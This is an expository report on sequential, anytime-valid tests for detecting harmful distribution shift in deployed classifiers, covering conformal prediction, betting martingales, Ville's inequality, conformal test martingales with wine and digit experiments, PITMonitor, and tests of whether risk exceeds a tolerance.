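# Sequential tests for harmful distribution shift and the decision to recalibrate

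## Calibrated thresholds, distribution shift and repeated testing

Many deployed machine-learning models decide a case only when their confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise hand it to a person, which is called deferral. Developers set the threshold using calibration data, which consists of labelled past cases. The error rate is then guaranteed to stay near a level the developers chose, as long as new cases come from the same process as the old ones. If that process changes after calibration, which is called a distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds.

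A sequential test for distribution shift processes cases one at a time, updates a running measure of the evidence for a change, and raises an alarm when that measure passes a preset level. Some tests respond to any departure from the calibration data, while others respond only to a rise in the error rate beyond a stated tolerance. After an alarm, the operator can defer more cases, recalibrate by resetting the threshold on recent labelled data without changing the model, or retrain the model.

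The example used throughout is a system that sorts incoming items into categories. It returns a set of candidate labels for each item. If the set holds one label, the system files the item; if it holds more than one, a person chooses. The developers used 1,000 calibration cases to set the threshold so that the set misses the right label 10% of the time, then measured that rate on 1,000 further labelled cases. The miss rate is the system's risk, or expected loss. The operators accept a miss rate of up to 15%, so their tolerance is 5 percentage points. Some time after launch, the incoming items change and the miss rate jumps to 25%. Apart from that jump, the figures are close to those of an experiment in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022), which put a set-valued predictor with a 10% miss rate on top of an image classifier,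 used 1,000 cases for tuning and 1,000 for measurement, and treated a 5-point loss as significant.

### How calibration data set the threshold

The usual method is split conformal prediction. It needs a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse an observation fits the model. For a classifier, this can be one minus the probability that the model gives to a label. The developers compute this score for the correct label of each of the 1,000 calibration cases and sort the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the target miss rate and n is the number of calibration cases. Here that is the 901st score. For a new item, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold were 0.83, the set would contain every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.17.

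The argument is short, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the full proof. The score of the new item's right label and the 1,000 calibration scores make 1,001 numbers. If every ordering of these numbers is equally likely and no two are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The set misses the right label exactly when that rank is 902 or higher. This is true of 100 of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance of a miss is just under 10%.

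The argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a system could reach any coverage target by returning all the labels every time, so the model's quality shows in the size of its sets. In the sorting example, larger sets mean more work for people.

The argument depends on every ordering of the observations being equally likely. This property, called exchangeability, means that their joint distribution stays the same under every permutation. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, though not independent, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than the usual assumption of independent and identically distributed data. A stream that drifts over the year is not exchangeable, since a late item is then more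 likely than an early one to get a high score, and its rank is no longer uniformly distributed.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a system of this kind for robots that take instructions in plain language. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model's probabilities for the five are used as scores. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise a person picks. Provided the person picks correctly, the robot fails only when the set of options that pass leaves out the right step, so a bound on the miss rate also bounds the failure rate.

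The 10% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, but an operator has only one. For independent draws, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage a particular calibration set delivers follows a Beta distribution (or does better than one, if scores can tie), with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). With 1,000 cases and a 10% target, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so a given threshold may well have a miss rate of 9% or 11% for as long as it is used. Ren and colleagues correct for this by aiming at a stricter level than they need, so that the threshold meets its target with 99% probability over the draw of their 400 calibration scenarios. For 1,000 cases, the same correction would mean aiming at roughly 8% misses to be 99% sure of staying under 10%. The developers of the sorting system instead dealt with the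 problem by measuring the rate on fresh cases.

Bad luck in calibration therefore has a real but small effect. By the same theorem, the chance of falling short by Δ or more is at most e^(−2nΔ²), which is 0.7% for a shortfall of 5 percentage points with 1,000 cases. Bad luck in calibration can't plausibly explain a miss rate of 25%.

The guarantee also averages over items, so the theorem allows the misses to be concentrated in one group of them. If the system files half of all items on its own and all the misses fall in that half, a fifth of the items it files are wrong, even though the overall miss rate is still 10%.

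Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on how much coverage can be lost when the data are not exchangeable, and it holds for any joint distribution of the data. The bound depends on how far the distribution of the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case moves when the new case is swapped with one of the calibration cases. This is measured in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The loss of coverage is at most the sum of these distances over all n calibration cases, divided by n + 1. Under exchangeability, a swap does not change the distribution, so the loss is zero. The proof needs only the distance between the sequences of scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the sequences of cases. For example, coverage does not fall if the images get darker but the scores stay the same.

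### Covariate, label and concept shift

The literature sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution of input and right label moves.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's age. If a hospital using the model starts to see more young adults, the shift is harmless, because the training data included plenty of them and their risk is lower and easier to predict. But the model has to extrapolate when the hospital uses it on patients much older than those in the training data, and its errors grow.

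In a label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of items within each label stays the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate this with two classes of points in the plane, each a round cloud with unit variance. In their harmless case, the centres are four units apart and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The best rule for the old mix has a calculated error of about 2% before the shift and 3% after it. In the harmful case, the centres are only two units apart, so the clouds overlap heavily, and the share of class 1 rises from 25% to 75%. The best rule for the old mix assigns more of the overlap to class 0, and its error rises from about 13% to about 26%. If the share of class 1 had fallen instead, the same rule would have become more accurate.

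In a concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Prinster and colleagues give the harmful example of a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children. The patients look the same, but the old predictions for them are now wrong. A concept shift in the sorting system can be harmless. Suppose the system always returns the labels "invoice" and "receipt" together for one type of item, and most such items used to be invoices but are now receipts. The set still contains the right label, and a person still decides.

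Real shifts rarely fit only one of these categories. In medical diagnosis, as Podkopaev and Ramdas note, a flu season changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change what its symptoms look like. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful. From here on, this report uses their definition of a harmful shift as one that raises the risk by more than the tolerance. By this standard, a drift from 10% to 13% in the sorting system is harmless, whatever caused it, and the jump to 25% is harmful.

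### Why an ordinary test fails under repeated looks

The operator could check every evening whether the miss rate has passed 15%, using an ordinary significance test at the 10% level. If the true rate is exactly 15%, any alarm is false, and the chance of one on a given evening is 10%. If each test used only that day's items, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten evenings would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If each test instead used all items since launch, successive tests would share data, so the chance would grow more slowly, but it would still grow as testing continued.

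Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this mistake. They drew sequences of zeros and ones in which a one had probability 0.6, and computed the textbook lower confidence bound for the mean, which is the sample average minus 1.28 standard errors. By the normal approximation, this bound lies above the true mean 10% of the time. They considered 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. In the first arm, they drew fresh data for each size and checked the bound once, and the false alarm rate stayed within 10%. In the second, they drew 1,000 sequences of 1,000 observations each, recomputed the bound as data arrived, and counted a sequence as a false alarm from the first time its bound exceeded 0.6. The share of false alarms soon passed 10%. With a bound based on betting, which the next subsection explains, the rate stayed within 10% in both arms.

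The obvious repair is a Bonferroni correction, which splits the 10% error budget among the looks so that the shares add up to no more than 10%. Since the number of looks has no limit, the shares have to shrink. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at each look and, alternatively, shrinking it with the square of the look's number. Both rules limit false alarms but widen the margin between the average and the bound below it. This margin can be calculated for their data, with a look after every 25 observations. At observation 1,000, the 40th look, it would be 2 percentage points for a single uncorrected test, about 6 with the squared rule and about 11 with halving. Under halving, the required certainty grows as fast as the data do, so the margin eventually stops shrinking. They also applied the squared rule to a look after every observation, which takes the margin to about 8 points.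 The betting bound was tighter in all these comparisons.

Bonferroni is so conservative because it ignores the overlap between successive tests. The average of the first 1,000 observations is almost the same as the average of the first 1,001, but the correction counts them as two separate chances of error.

The problem is much older than machine learning. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the warnings back to the 1940s, when William Feller saw researchers of extra-sensory perception collecting data until the result was significant. In 1954, Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists that the paper cites, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. A careful experimenter might avoid repeated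 checks, but a monitor has to check every case. It therefore needs an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error guarantee however often and whenever someone inspects the results.

### A gambler's capital and Ville's inequality

Such tests are based on betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis, the claim that there is nothing to detect. Before each case, she chooses the factor by which each possible outcome will multiply her capital. No factor may be negative, and the expected factor may not exceed 1 if the null hypothesis is true. She stakes all her capital on every bet. Her capital after t cases, M(t), is a test martingale, a non-negative process that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow if the null hypothesis is true. (Strictly, a martingale stays level in expectation, and a process that may also fall in expectation is a supermartingale.) If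 her capital becomes large, either she has been very lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

In the sorting example, the null hypothesis is that the miss rate is at most 15%. Each miss multiplies the gambler's capital by 5/3, and each hit multiplies it by 15/17. At a miss rate of exactly 15%, the expected factor is 0.15 × 5/3 + 0.85 × 15/17 = 1, and at lower miss rates it is less than 1, so under the null hypothesis the bet is fair or unfavourable to the gambler. At a miss rate of 25%, the expected factor is 1.08. The two factors equal 0.25/0.15 and 0.75/0.85, which are the likelihoods of a miss and a hit under a 25% miss rate divided by their likelihoods under a 15% one. Ramdas and colleagues explain that, for a known alternative, no other bet makes the logarithm of the capital grow faster in expectation. Here the growth is about 3.4% per case, which turns one unit into twenty after roughly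 90 cases. An operator does not know beforehand that the miss rate will be 25%, so the gambler spreads her money over several alternatives or estimates the likely one from the cases so far, and her capital grows somewhat more slowly.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, gives a way to judge whether the capital is large. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c.

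For the proof, let the gambler stop betting the first time her capital reaches c, and keep what she has from then on. The decision to stop uses only outcomes she has already seen, and from that point her capital simply stands still, so the stopped capital is still not expected to grow. Its expected value after n cases is therefore at most 1. If the capital reached c within those n cases, the stopped capital is at least c; if it did not, the stopped capital is at least 0. Hence

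1 ≥ E[stopped capital after n cases] ≥ c × P(the capital reaches c within n cases).

Dividing by c gives a chance of at most 1/c for every n. The bound does not depend on n, so it still holds as n grows without limit, which is the claim.

Raising the alarm when capital reaches 20 thus keeps the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life to at most 5%, even with a check after every case. This bound is nearly tight. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the slack comes mainly from overshoot, because capital moves in jumps and usually lands somewhat above the threshold c when it crosses.

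For some null hypotheses, such as exchangeability, no useful test martingale exists. The set of exchangeable distributions is so rich that a bet that is fair under all of them can never make money, whatever the true distribution. One solution is to show the gambler only part of the information in the data, such as conformal p-values, which record the rank of each new score among earlier ones. The other is to let her play many games at once, one against each distribution in the null hypothesis, and report her smallest capital. Her smallest capital is an e-process, which is a non-negative process whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any stopping time (a rule for stopping that uses only the data so far). Every test martingale is an e-process, but some e-processes are not test martingales. Ville's inequality also holds for e-processes, so raising an alarm when the process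 reaches 1/α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α.

The same betting method can also estimate the miss rate through a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence bounds, one after each case, that all hold at once with the stated probability. The method runs a separate game against each candidate value of the miss rate. For a 95% sequence, it keeps after each case the values against which the gambler has less than 20 units. The true value drops out only if the capital in its game reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most 5%. An ordinary 95% interval has this guarantee only for one sample size fixed in advance. Because the confidence sequence is valid after every case, the operator of the sorting system can watch its lower end and raise an alarm when it passes 15%.

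### False alarms and detection delay

Let N be the number of cases processed when the alarm sounds, with N infinite if it never does. The false-alarm probability, which Ville's inequality bounds, is the chance that N is finite when there is nothing to detect. The average run length is the expected value of N under the same condition. A monitor with a false-alarm probability of 5% has an infinite average run length, because there is a 95% chance that its alarm never sounds.

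The detection delay is the number of cases between a change and the alarm. It depends on when the change happens and on the cases before it, so Podkopaev and Ramdas define the worst-case average delay as the expected delay under the least favourable combination of change time and preceding cases.

How long the gambler's capital takes to reach 20 after a shift depends heavily on what happened before it. If the miss rate is 25% from the first day, the capital reaches 20 after about 90 cases. If the system instead runs for 1,000 cases at its proper 10% before shifting, the capital shrinks by about 6% per case over that period, until almost nothing is left. The gambler then needs about 1,800 shifted cases to get back to one unit, and about 90 more to reach 20.

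A standard remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas take from Lorden (1971), is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The test that starts at the moment of change has a full unit to bet with, so the delay is back to about 90 cases or fewer. But because the number of tests keeps growing, the probability of a false alarm no longer has a useful bound. The method guarantees only that the average run length, the number of cases before a false alarm, is at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. With δ at 5%, that is only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000 cases, the operator has to set δ to 1 in 10,000 and wait until a test's capital reaches 10,000 units before raising an alarm. Whether to control the probability of a false alarm or the average run length depends on the consequences of a false alarm and on how long the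 system will run.

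## Testing whether new data still resemble the calibration data

Besides betting against a 15% miss rate, an operator can test the much broader null hypothesis that the calibration cases and the items since launch together form one exchangeable sequence. As long as they do, the argument behind the 10% guarantee still applies. The usual test is the conformal test martingale, in which a gambler sees only conformal p-values and bets that they are not uniform.

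### From a score to an alarm

For each new case, the test takes five steps:

1. The software computes the nonconformity score α_n of the case.
2. It compares this score with all scores so far, including those of the calibration cases, and turns the rank into a conformal p-value: p_n = (#{i : α_i > α_n} + θ_n × #{i : α_i = α_n}) / n. Here i runs from 1 to n, and θ_n is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.
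3. Before she sees p_n, the gambler chooses a betting function f_n, which may not be negative and must average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1.
4. Her capital is multiplied by f_n(p_n).
5. If her capital has reached a preset level c, the monitor raises an alarm. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/c.

Suppose the record holds the 1,000 calibration cases and one new item arrives, so n is 1,001. If 30 earlier scores are higher than the new one, none equals it, and θ is 0.4, the p-value is 30.4/1,001, or about 0.03. The new item counts as tied with itself, so θ adds 0.4 to the 30 higher scores. A miss under the original threshold has at most 99 calibration scores above it, so right after launch every miss gets a p-value below 0.10.

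The random number spreads each rank evenly over an interval of width 1/n, so that the p-value can be exactly uniform. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, gives another reason for using random numbers: they obscure what the gambler can learn about the observations from changes in her capital. Without them, if the observations were only zeros and ones, she could infer each one, and hiding the observations from her would achieve nothing.

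### Why the p-values are independent and uniform

Under exchangeability, the p-values are independent, even though each one compares a new score with the same growing record. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a closely related result for prediction sets that the software recomputes after every case. Misses at different times are independent, although each case helps to build all later sets.

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) explains why the p-values are independent by working backwards from the last case. We can think of a sequence of N cases as an unordered bag that is drawn first and then put in order. Under exchangeability, each case in the bag is equally likely to come last, so p_N is uniform. The value of p_N depends only on the contents of the bag, which case came last and θ_N. Knowing these gives no information about the order of the other N − 1 cases. Each of them is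 still equally likely to have come last among those that remain, so p_(N−1) is uniform whatever the value of p_N. The same argument applies at every step back to the first case. Each p-value is therefore uniform given all the later ones, which makes them independent.

With three cases, one can check by counting that the ranks are independent when every order of arrival is equally likely. Three different scores can arrive in six orders. The second case can rank first or second among the first two, and the third can rank first, second or third among all three, so there are six possible pairs of ranks. Each order gives a different pair. If the six orders are equally likely, so are the six pairs, and knowing the second case's rank therefore doesn't help predict the third's.

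The proof requires a score that treats all cases in the record alike, regardless of order. A model trained on separate data and then kept fixed meets this requirement. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) extends this step to a stream in which only some cases follow the null hypothesis, and to a score function that changes as data come in. The p-values of the null cases are still independent if the function treats those cases symmetrically.

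### Betting functions and the Simple Jumper

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use the betting functions

f(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5), with e equal to −1, 0 or 1.

With e = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values, so her capital grows by half if p is 0 and falls by half if p is 1. With e = 1, she bets on large p-values. With e = 0, the factor is always 1, so her capital doesn't change. Each function averages 1 over uniform p-values, so all three bets are fair.

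She doesn't know in advance which bet will pay, so the algorithm, called the Simple Jumper, splits her money equally among three accounts, one for each value of e. Before each case, it moves 1% of each account into a pot and divides the pot equally among the accounts. It then places a separate bet from each account, and her capital is the sum of the three. Because of the pot, every account starts each round with at least a third of a percent of the total. If the p-values first run high and later run low, the account used to bet on small values still has money to bet.

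Suppose the gambler starts with one unit right after the calibration cases, and the next six p-values are 0.60, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10. The accounts then change as follows, with the last digit rounded.

| Case | p-value | Bets on small p | No bet | Bets on large p | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 1.000 |
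| 2 | 0.30 | 0.360 | 0.333 | 0.293 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.504 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 1.013 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.729 | 0.333 | 0.098 | 1.160 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.073 | 0.334 | 0.052 | 1.459 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.494 | 0.335 | 0.034 | 1.864 |

Before the fourth case, the three accounts hold 0.504, 0.333 and 0.176, or 1.013 in all. Each pays in 1% of its balance and gets back a third of the total paid in, 0.01013, so the first account goes into the bet with 0.99 × 0.504 + 0.0034 = 0.502. The p-value is 0.05, so the first account's balance is multiplied by 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 and ends at 0.729.

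After four strange cases in a row, the capital has not yet doubled. If every further p-value were 0.10, the capital would pass 100 at the 19th case. Even if every p-value were 0 from the start, passing 100 would take 15 cases, because no bet can multiply the capital by more than 1.5. The bets lose capital when nothing changes, typically about 0.4% per case for the Simple Jumper in simulations by Vovk and colleagues.

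### From testing exchangeability to detecting changes

Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, trace the method to a 2003 paper by Vovk and colleagues, who wanted to test exchangeability itself. A standard example from that line of work is the USPS dataset of 9,298 images of handwritten digits. Vovk reports that a conformal test martingale run through these images in their original order grew from 1 to more than 10^18, so the images are plainly not exchangeable. In 2005, Shen-Shyang Ho became the first to try using such martingales to find when a change occurs, but he considered only two versions.

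Volkhonskiy and colleagues reduced the computation the method needs and compared many versions of it. The original method recomputed the scores of all earlier cases whenever a new one arrived. They instead scored each case once, against a fixed training set, and found almost no difference in detection delay. They also replaced the capital with a statistic whose logarithm restarts from zero whenever the capital reaches a new low, which is a form of the classical CUSUM procedure. The bound from Ville's inequality no longer applies to this statistic, so they set the alarm level by simulation.

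Their data were draws from a normal distribution whose mean jumps from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2. For a jump to 1 after 100 cases, with a 5% chance of an alarm before the jump and a score based on the distance to the nearest training points, the mean delay depended strongly on the bet:

- A betting function that pays 1.5 for p-values below 0.5 and 0.5 for the rest took 34 cases.
- A function shaped beforehand on an example of a similar change also took 34.
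- A function that follows the last 100 p-values took 65, since it has to see strange p-values before it can bet on them.
- The mixture of power functions from the 2003 paper took 193.

A classical CUSUM detector given both exact distributions needed only 6 cases. The first of these bets needed 14 with a different score, which compares the likelihood of a case before and after the change. But that score was designed for a new mean near 1, which happened to be correct, and an operator rarely has such information.

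In the sorting example, the shape of the bet strongly affects how fast the capital grows. If the miss rate jumps from 10% to 25% while the scores of hits and of misses each keep their old distribution, p-values below 0.10 become 2.5 times as frequent and all others become a sixth rarer. The best bet multiplies the capital by exactly these factors, 2.5 and 0.83, which at first adds an average of about 0.092 per case to the capital's natural logarithm. The bet against a 15% miss rate adds 0.034, and the Simple Jumper's bet on small p-values adds only about 0.024, because a straight line fits this pattern badly. However, the best bet tests the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, so a harmless drift from 10% to 13% also counts as evidence against it.

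### White wines, then red wines

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on the Wine Quality dataset, which has 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. The task is to predict a quality score between 0 and 10 from eleven measurements such as alcohol and residual sugar. They set aside 1,599 white wines as a test set without a shift, and split the other 3,299 into three parts. They used each part in turn as calibration data for a model trained on the other two. They then ran the Simple Jumper on the calibration wines followed by a test set, either the held-out white wines or the red ones.

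For the main run, Vovk and colleagues predicted wine quality with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Their score was the signed residual, the true quality minus the predicted quality. On the red wines, all three martingales began to rise steeply soon after the change and ended near 10^70. On the white wines, their capital shrank. Vovk and colleagues suggest raising an alarm at 100, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1% for each martingale and at most 3% for any of the three.

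A final capital of 10^70 shows little about how quickly the test detects the shift, since the capital reaches the alarm threshold of 100 long before that. A second experiment measured the delay, using 1,000 white wines for training and 1,000 for calibration, followed by 1,000 red wines. It was repeated 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of red wines up to the alarm, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

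| Model | Signed residual | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 (44–72) | 88 (62–143) |
| Random forest | 70 (56–87) | 222 (131–538) |
| Nearest neighbour | 92 (69–138) | 192 (114–416) |
| Support vector regression | 156 (100–294) | 720 (300–no alarm) |

The quickest score was the distance from a wine's eleven measurements to those of the nearest wine in the training set. This score does not use the wine's quality. Its median delay was 29 red wines, with quartiles of 26 and 32.

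These delays are partly due to the capital the gambler loses before the first red wine arrives. She starts with one unit at the first calibration wine and, at the usual rate of loss, has about a fiftieth of a unit left by then. The operator could reset her capital to 1 at that point, because the calibration wines are in random order and don't need to be tested for exchangeability. Vovk and colleagues expect only a marginal gain from this.

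The experiment is also an easy case, because red and white wines differ in chemistry and the data switch from one to the other all at once. It shows that the method works on real measurements and how much the score matters, but the delays probably would not carry over to a slow drift.

### What the choice of score makes visible

A conformal test martingale can detect only changes that alter the distribution of the scores. Any score gives the same protection against false alarms, so the choice of score affects only which changes the test detects and how soon.

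The distance score responds to new kinds of input. It needs no labels, so it works even when the right answers are never known. But it can raise an alarm over inputs that the model handles well, and it cannot detect a pure concept shift. If tasters changed their standards while the wines stayed the same, the distances would not change.

Computing residuals requires the true quality of each wine, and their distribution changes when the model's predictions go wrong in a new way. If a model still predicts well under a moderate covariate shift, its residuals keep the same distribution and the test raises no alarm. Vovk and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model doesn't need retraining. In their first experiment, the neural network lost the most accuracy on red wines, and the martingales based on it also grew the fastest.

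The choice between signed and absolute residuals also matters. If a model starts to rate most wines too high, the signed residuals all shift in one direction, while their absolute values may grow only a little. The large gap between the two columns of the table suggests that something like this happened with the red wines. If the errors instead grow equally in both directions, the signed residuals produce many p-values near 0 and many near 1, and their average stays at 0.5. The Simple Jumper gains nothing from this, because the expected factor of a straight-line bet depends only on the average p-value. Absolute residuals would put the p-values of all the large errors at the same end, where the Simple Jumper can bet on them.

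An operator can also rank each new case only among earlier cases with the same label, as Vovk does. The resulting p-values stay uniform if only the label frequencies change, so an alarm means that items of some label have come to look different. (Vovk calls this a concept shift, though the term usually means something else.) The labels need not be exchangeable. In a handwritten letter, a "q" is almost always followed by a "u", but the test can still detect a change in how the writer forms a "q". A second martingale, whose scores depend only on the labels, can detect changes in their frequency. The two sets of p-values are independent under exchangeability, so the gambler may multiply the two capitals and still have a valid test.

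On the USPS digits, the same-label martingale reached about 10^10 and began to rise only in the last 2,007 images, which came from the original test set. The label-only martingale ended higher than the general martingale, which reached 10^18, so a change in the mix of digits is enough to explain the general martingale's result. With different scores for the same-label and label-only martingales, their product reached 5 × 10^43. Vovk chose the settings partly because those settings had worked on this dataset before, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works.

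Exchangeability can also fail in ways that don't matter in practice. If invoices arrive every morning and receipts every afternoon, the items follow a daily order that a sensitive martingale will detect. Vovk and colleagues recommend adding new cases in shuffled batches of reasonable size, which removes such patterns within each batch but delays testing until the batch is full.

### Why the capital stops growing

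The test adds each new case to the record it uses for later comparisons. After a lasting change, the record contains more and more scores from the new distribution, so new scores look less and less strange.

In the sorting example, suppose the record holds 1,000 calibration cases and the miss rate jumps to 25% right after launch. At first, 25% of new scores fall among the strangest 10% of the record, and the best possible bet has a growth rate of 9.2% per case. After 1,000 new items, half the record is new, and scores above the old threshold make up 17.5% of it. The 25% of new scores above that threshold is then only 1.4 times the expected share, and the growth rate falls to 1.8%. After 9,000 new items, scores above the old threshold make up 23.5% of the record, and the growth rate falls to 0.06%.

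Added up over all future cases, this growth has a limit. For a record of N cases before the change, the logarithm of the capital can rise in expectation by roughly

N × [0.9 ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25)] = 0.072 N.

With 1,000 earlier cases, the best bets could turn one unit into about 10^31, far above any practical alarm level. With 50, they would turn it into only about 37, so an alarm set at 100 would probably never sound. For the harmless drift to 13%, the same calculation gives about 70 units with 1,000 earlier cases and more than 10^18 with 10,000. A longer record therefore makes the test more likely to detect real damage, but also more likely to raise an alarm over shifts within the tolerance.

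The wine experiment shows this effect. With absolute residuals from the random forest, one of the three martingales stopped growing around the 2,000th wine, when the record held 1,100 white wines and about 900 red ones. Vovk and colleagues describe the red wines as having become "a new normal". Volkhonskiy and colleagues point out that a gambler who knows the old distribution avoids this problem, because her null hypothesis stays fixed and her capital keeps growing exponentially. A conformal martingale has to learn the old distribution from a record that comes to include the new data. A flat capital curve long after launch therefore does not prove that the data still resemble the calibration data, because they may have changed long ago.

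### PITMonitor and probabilistic forecasts

When a model returns a whole probability distribution for the outcome instead of a set of labels, the natural score is the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are right, but too many lie near 0 and 1 if the model is overconfident. Vovk and colleagues tried a PIT score on the wines, using the spread of the predictions in the random forest. Its median delay was 199 red wines, compared with 70 for the signed residual.

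*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, a monitor based on this transform. Its null hypothesis is that the PIT values are independent draws from one distribution, which need not be uniform. The monitor therefore tests only for changes in calibration, and a model that stays equally overconfident causes no alarm. It compares the PIT values only with each other, so it can start at the first case without a separate set of calibration data.

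PITMonitor converts each PIT value into a conformal p-value using its rank among the values so far. It sorts the p-values into 100 bins and bets on where the next one will fall, in proportion to each bin's count. Every count starts at one. If a bin has held 3% of the p-values so far, the bet multiplies the stake by about 3 when the next p-value falls into that bin.

Because the time of the change is unknown, PITMonitor opens a new bet at every case. The bet that opens at case t gets a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)), and these stakes add up to 1. The sum of the bets is therefore an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm probability to at most α. Restarting with a full unit at every case would not give this guarantee. But late bets start with so little that, with α at 5%, a bet that opens after 2,500 cases has to multiply its stake by about 125 million before it can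 raise an alarm alone.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven standard drift detectors on FriedmanDrift, an artificial stream of regression data. A neural network trained on 10,000 cases predicted a normal distribution for each outcome. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 cases before the drift began and 2,500 after. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and detected the drift in all the others. The mean detection delay was 77 cases for a sudden change across all inputs and 189 for a gradual one.

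PITMonitor's detection delay was 1,919 cases for a local drift, which starts in part of the input space and then spreads in two jumps. At first, most cases still come from the unchanged region, so their p-values give little evidence of a change. Meanwhile, the record fills up with cases from after the change. The alarm usually came only after the drift had spread. After an alarm, PITMonitor also estimates when the change began. This estimate was off by an average of 1 case for the sudden change and 7 for the gradual one, but by more than 1,800 for the local drift.

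ADWIN, an older detector that compares older and newer data within a window of adjustable length, did better than PITMonitor on every measure in this benchmark. It had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and mean delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases. Farran replies that ADWIN limits false alarms only within a single window, so they can accumulate in a longer stream, whereas PITMonitor's bound holds however long the stream runs. This is correct in theory, but 2,500 cases without a shift are too few to show whether it matters in practice. Four of the other detectors, all with default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams.

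A long quiet period also hurts PITMonitor, because its histogram fills up with uniform p-values. Farran derives how fast the histogram adapts to a shift. For p-values distributed like those in the sorting example after the shift, the expected factor per case would eventually reach 1.25. After 100 shifted cases, it is about 1.06 if the shift came after 250 cases, but below 1.01 if it came after 2,500. The calculation assumes that the p-values stay as far from uniform as they were right after the change, so the true factors are lower. Farran suggests using fewer bins or emptying the histogram from time to time.

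PITMonitor raises an alarm whether a model's calibration improves or worsens. After an alarm, the operator can look at the histogram of PIT values to see which way the forecasts have moved.

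## Testing whether the error rate has risen beyond a tolerance

A conformal test martingale responds to any change in the scores, including changes that don't affect the error rate. If the correct labels arrive soon after the decisions, the operator can test the error rate directly, as the gambler did when she bet against a 15% miss rate. She assumed that the miss rate before the shift was exactly 10%. In practice, the operator has only an estimate from 1,000 cases, and the miss rate after launch may drift instead of jumping. The procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows for both.

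### Fixed, running and relative limits

Podkopaev and Ramdas call the process that generated the labelled data before launch the source, and the process that generates cases after launch the target. Write R_S for the source risk, R_T for the target risk and ε for the tolerance. The simplest null hypothesis is

R_T ≤ R_S + ε.

In the sorting example, the right-hand side is 10% + 5% = 15%. This version assumes that all items after launch are drawn independently from one distribution, which may differ from the source distribution. That is a strong assumption for a system whose inputs change slowly.

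A weaker assumption is that the items are independent but each may come from its own distribution, with its own risk R_i. The test then concerns the running risk, the average of these risks since monitoring began:

(R_1 + … + R_t)/t ≤ R_S + ε for every t.

The running risk lags behind the current risk. If the sorting system runs for 1,000 items at a 10% error rate and then jumps to 25%, the running risk reaches 15% only after 500 more items. Until then the null hypothesis is true, and any alarm would be a false alarm.

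The tolerance can also be relative, which gives the null hypothesis R_T ≤ (1 + ε)R_S. In the sorting example, a relative tolerance of 50% gives the same 15% limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest this version for losses other than the error rate. In one simulation, they monitor the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and accept a relative rise of 10%. An operator who only wants accuracy to stay above 80% can set that limit directly, without estimating the source risk.

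The loss has to be bounded, and from here on it lies between 0 and 1. If it were unbounded, like the logarithmic loss, a very rare and very large value could dominate the expected loss without ever appearing in the sample. Many losses are bounded, including ones that penalize some kinds of error more than others.

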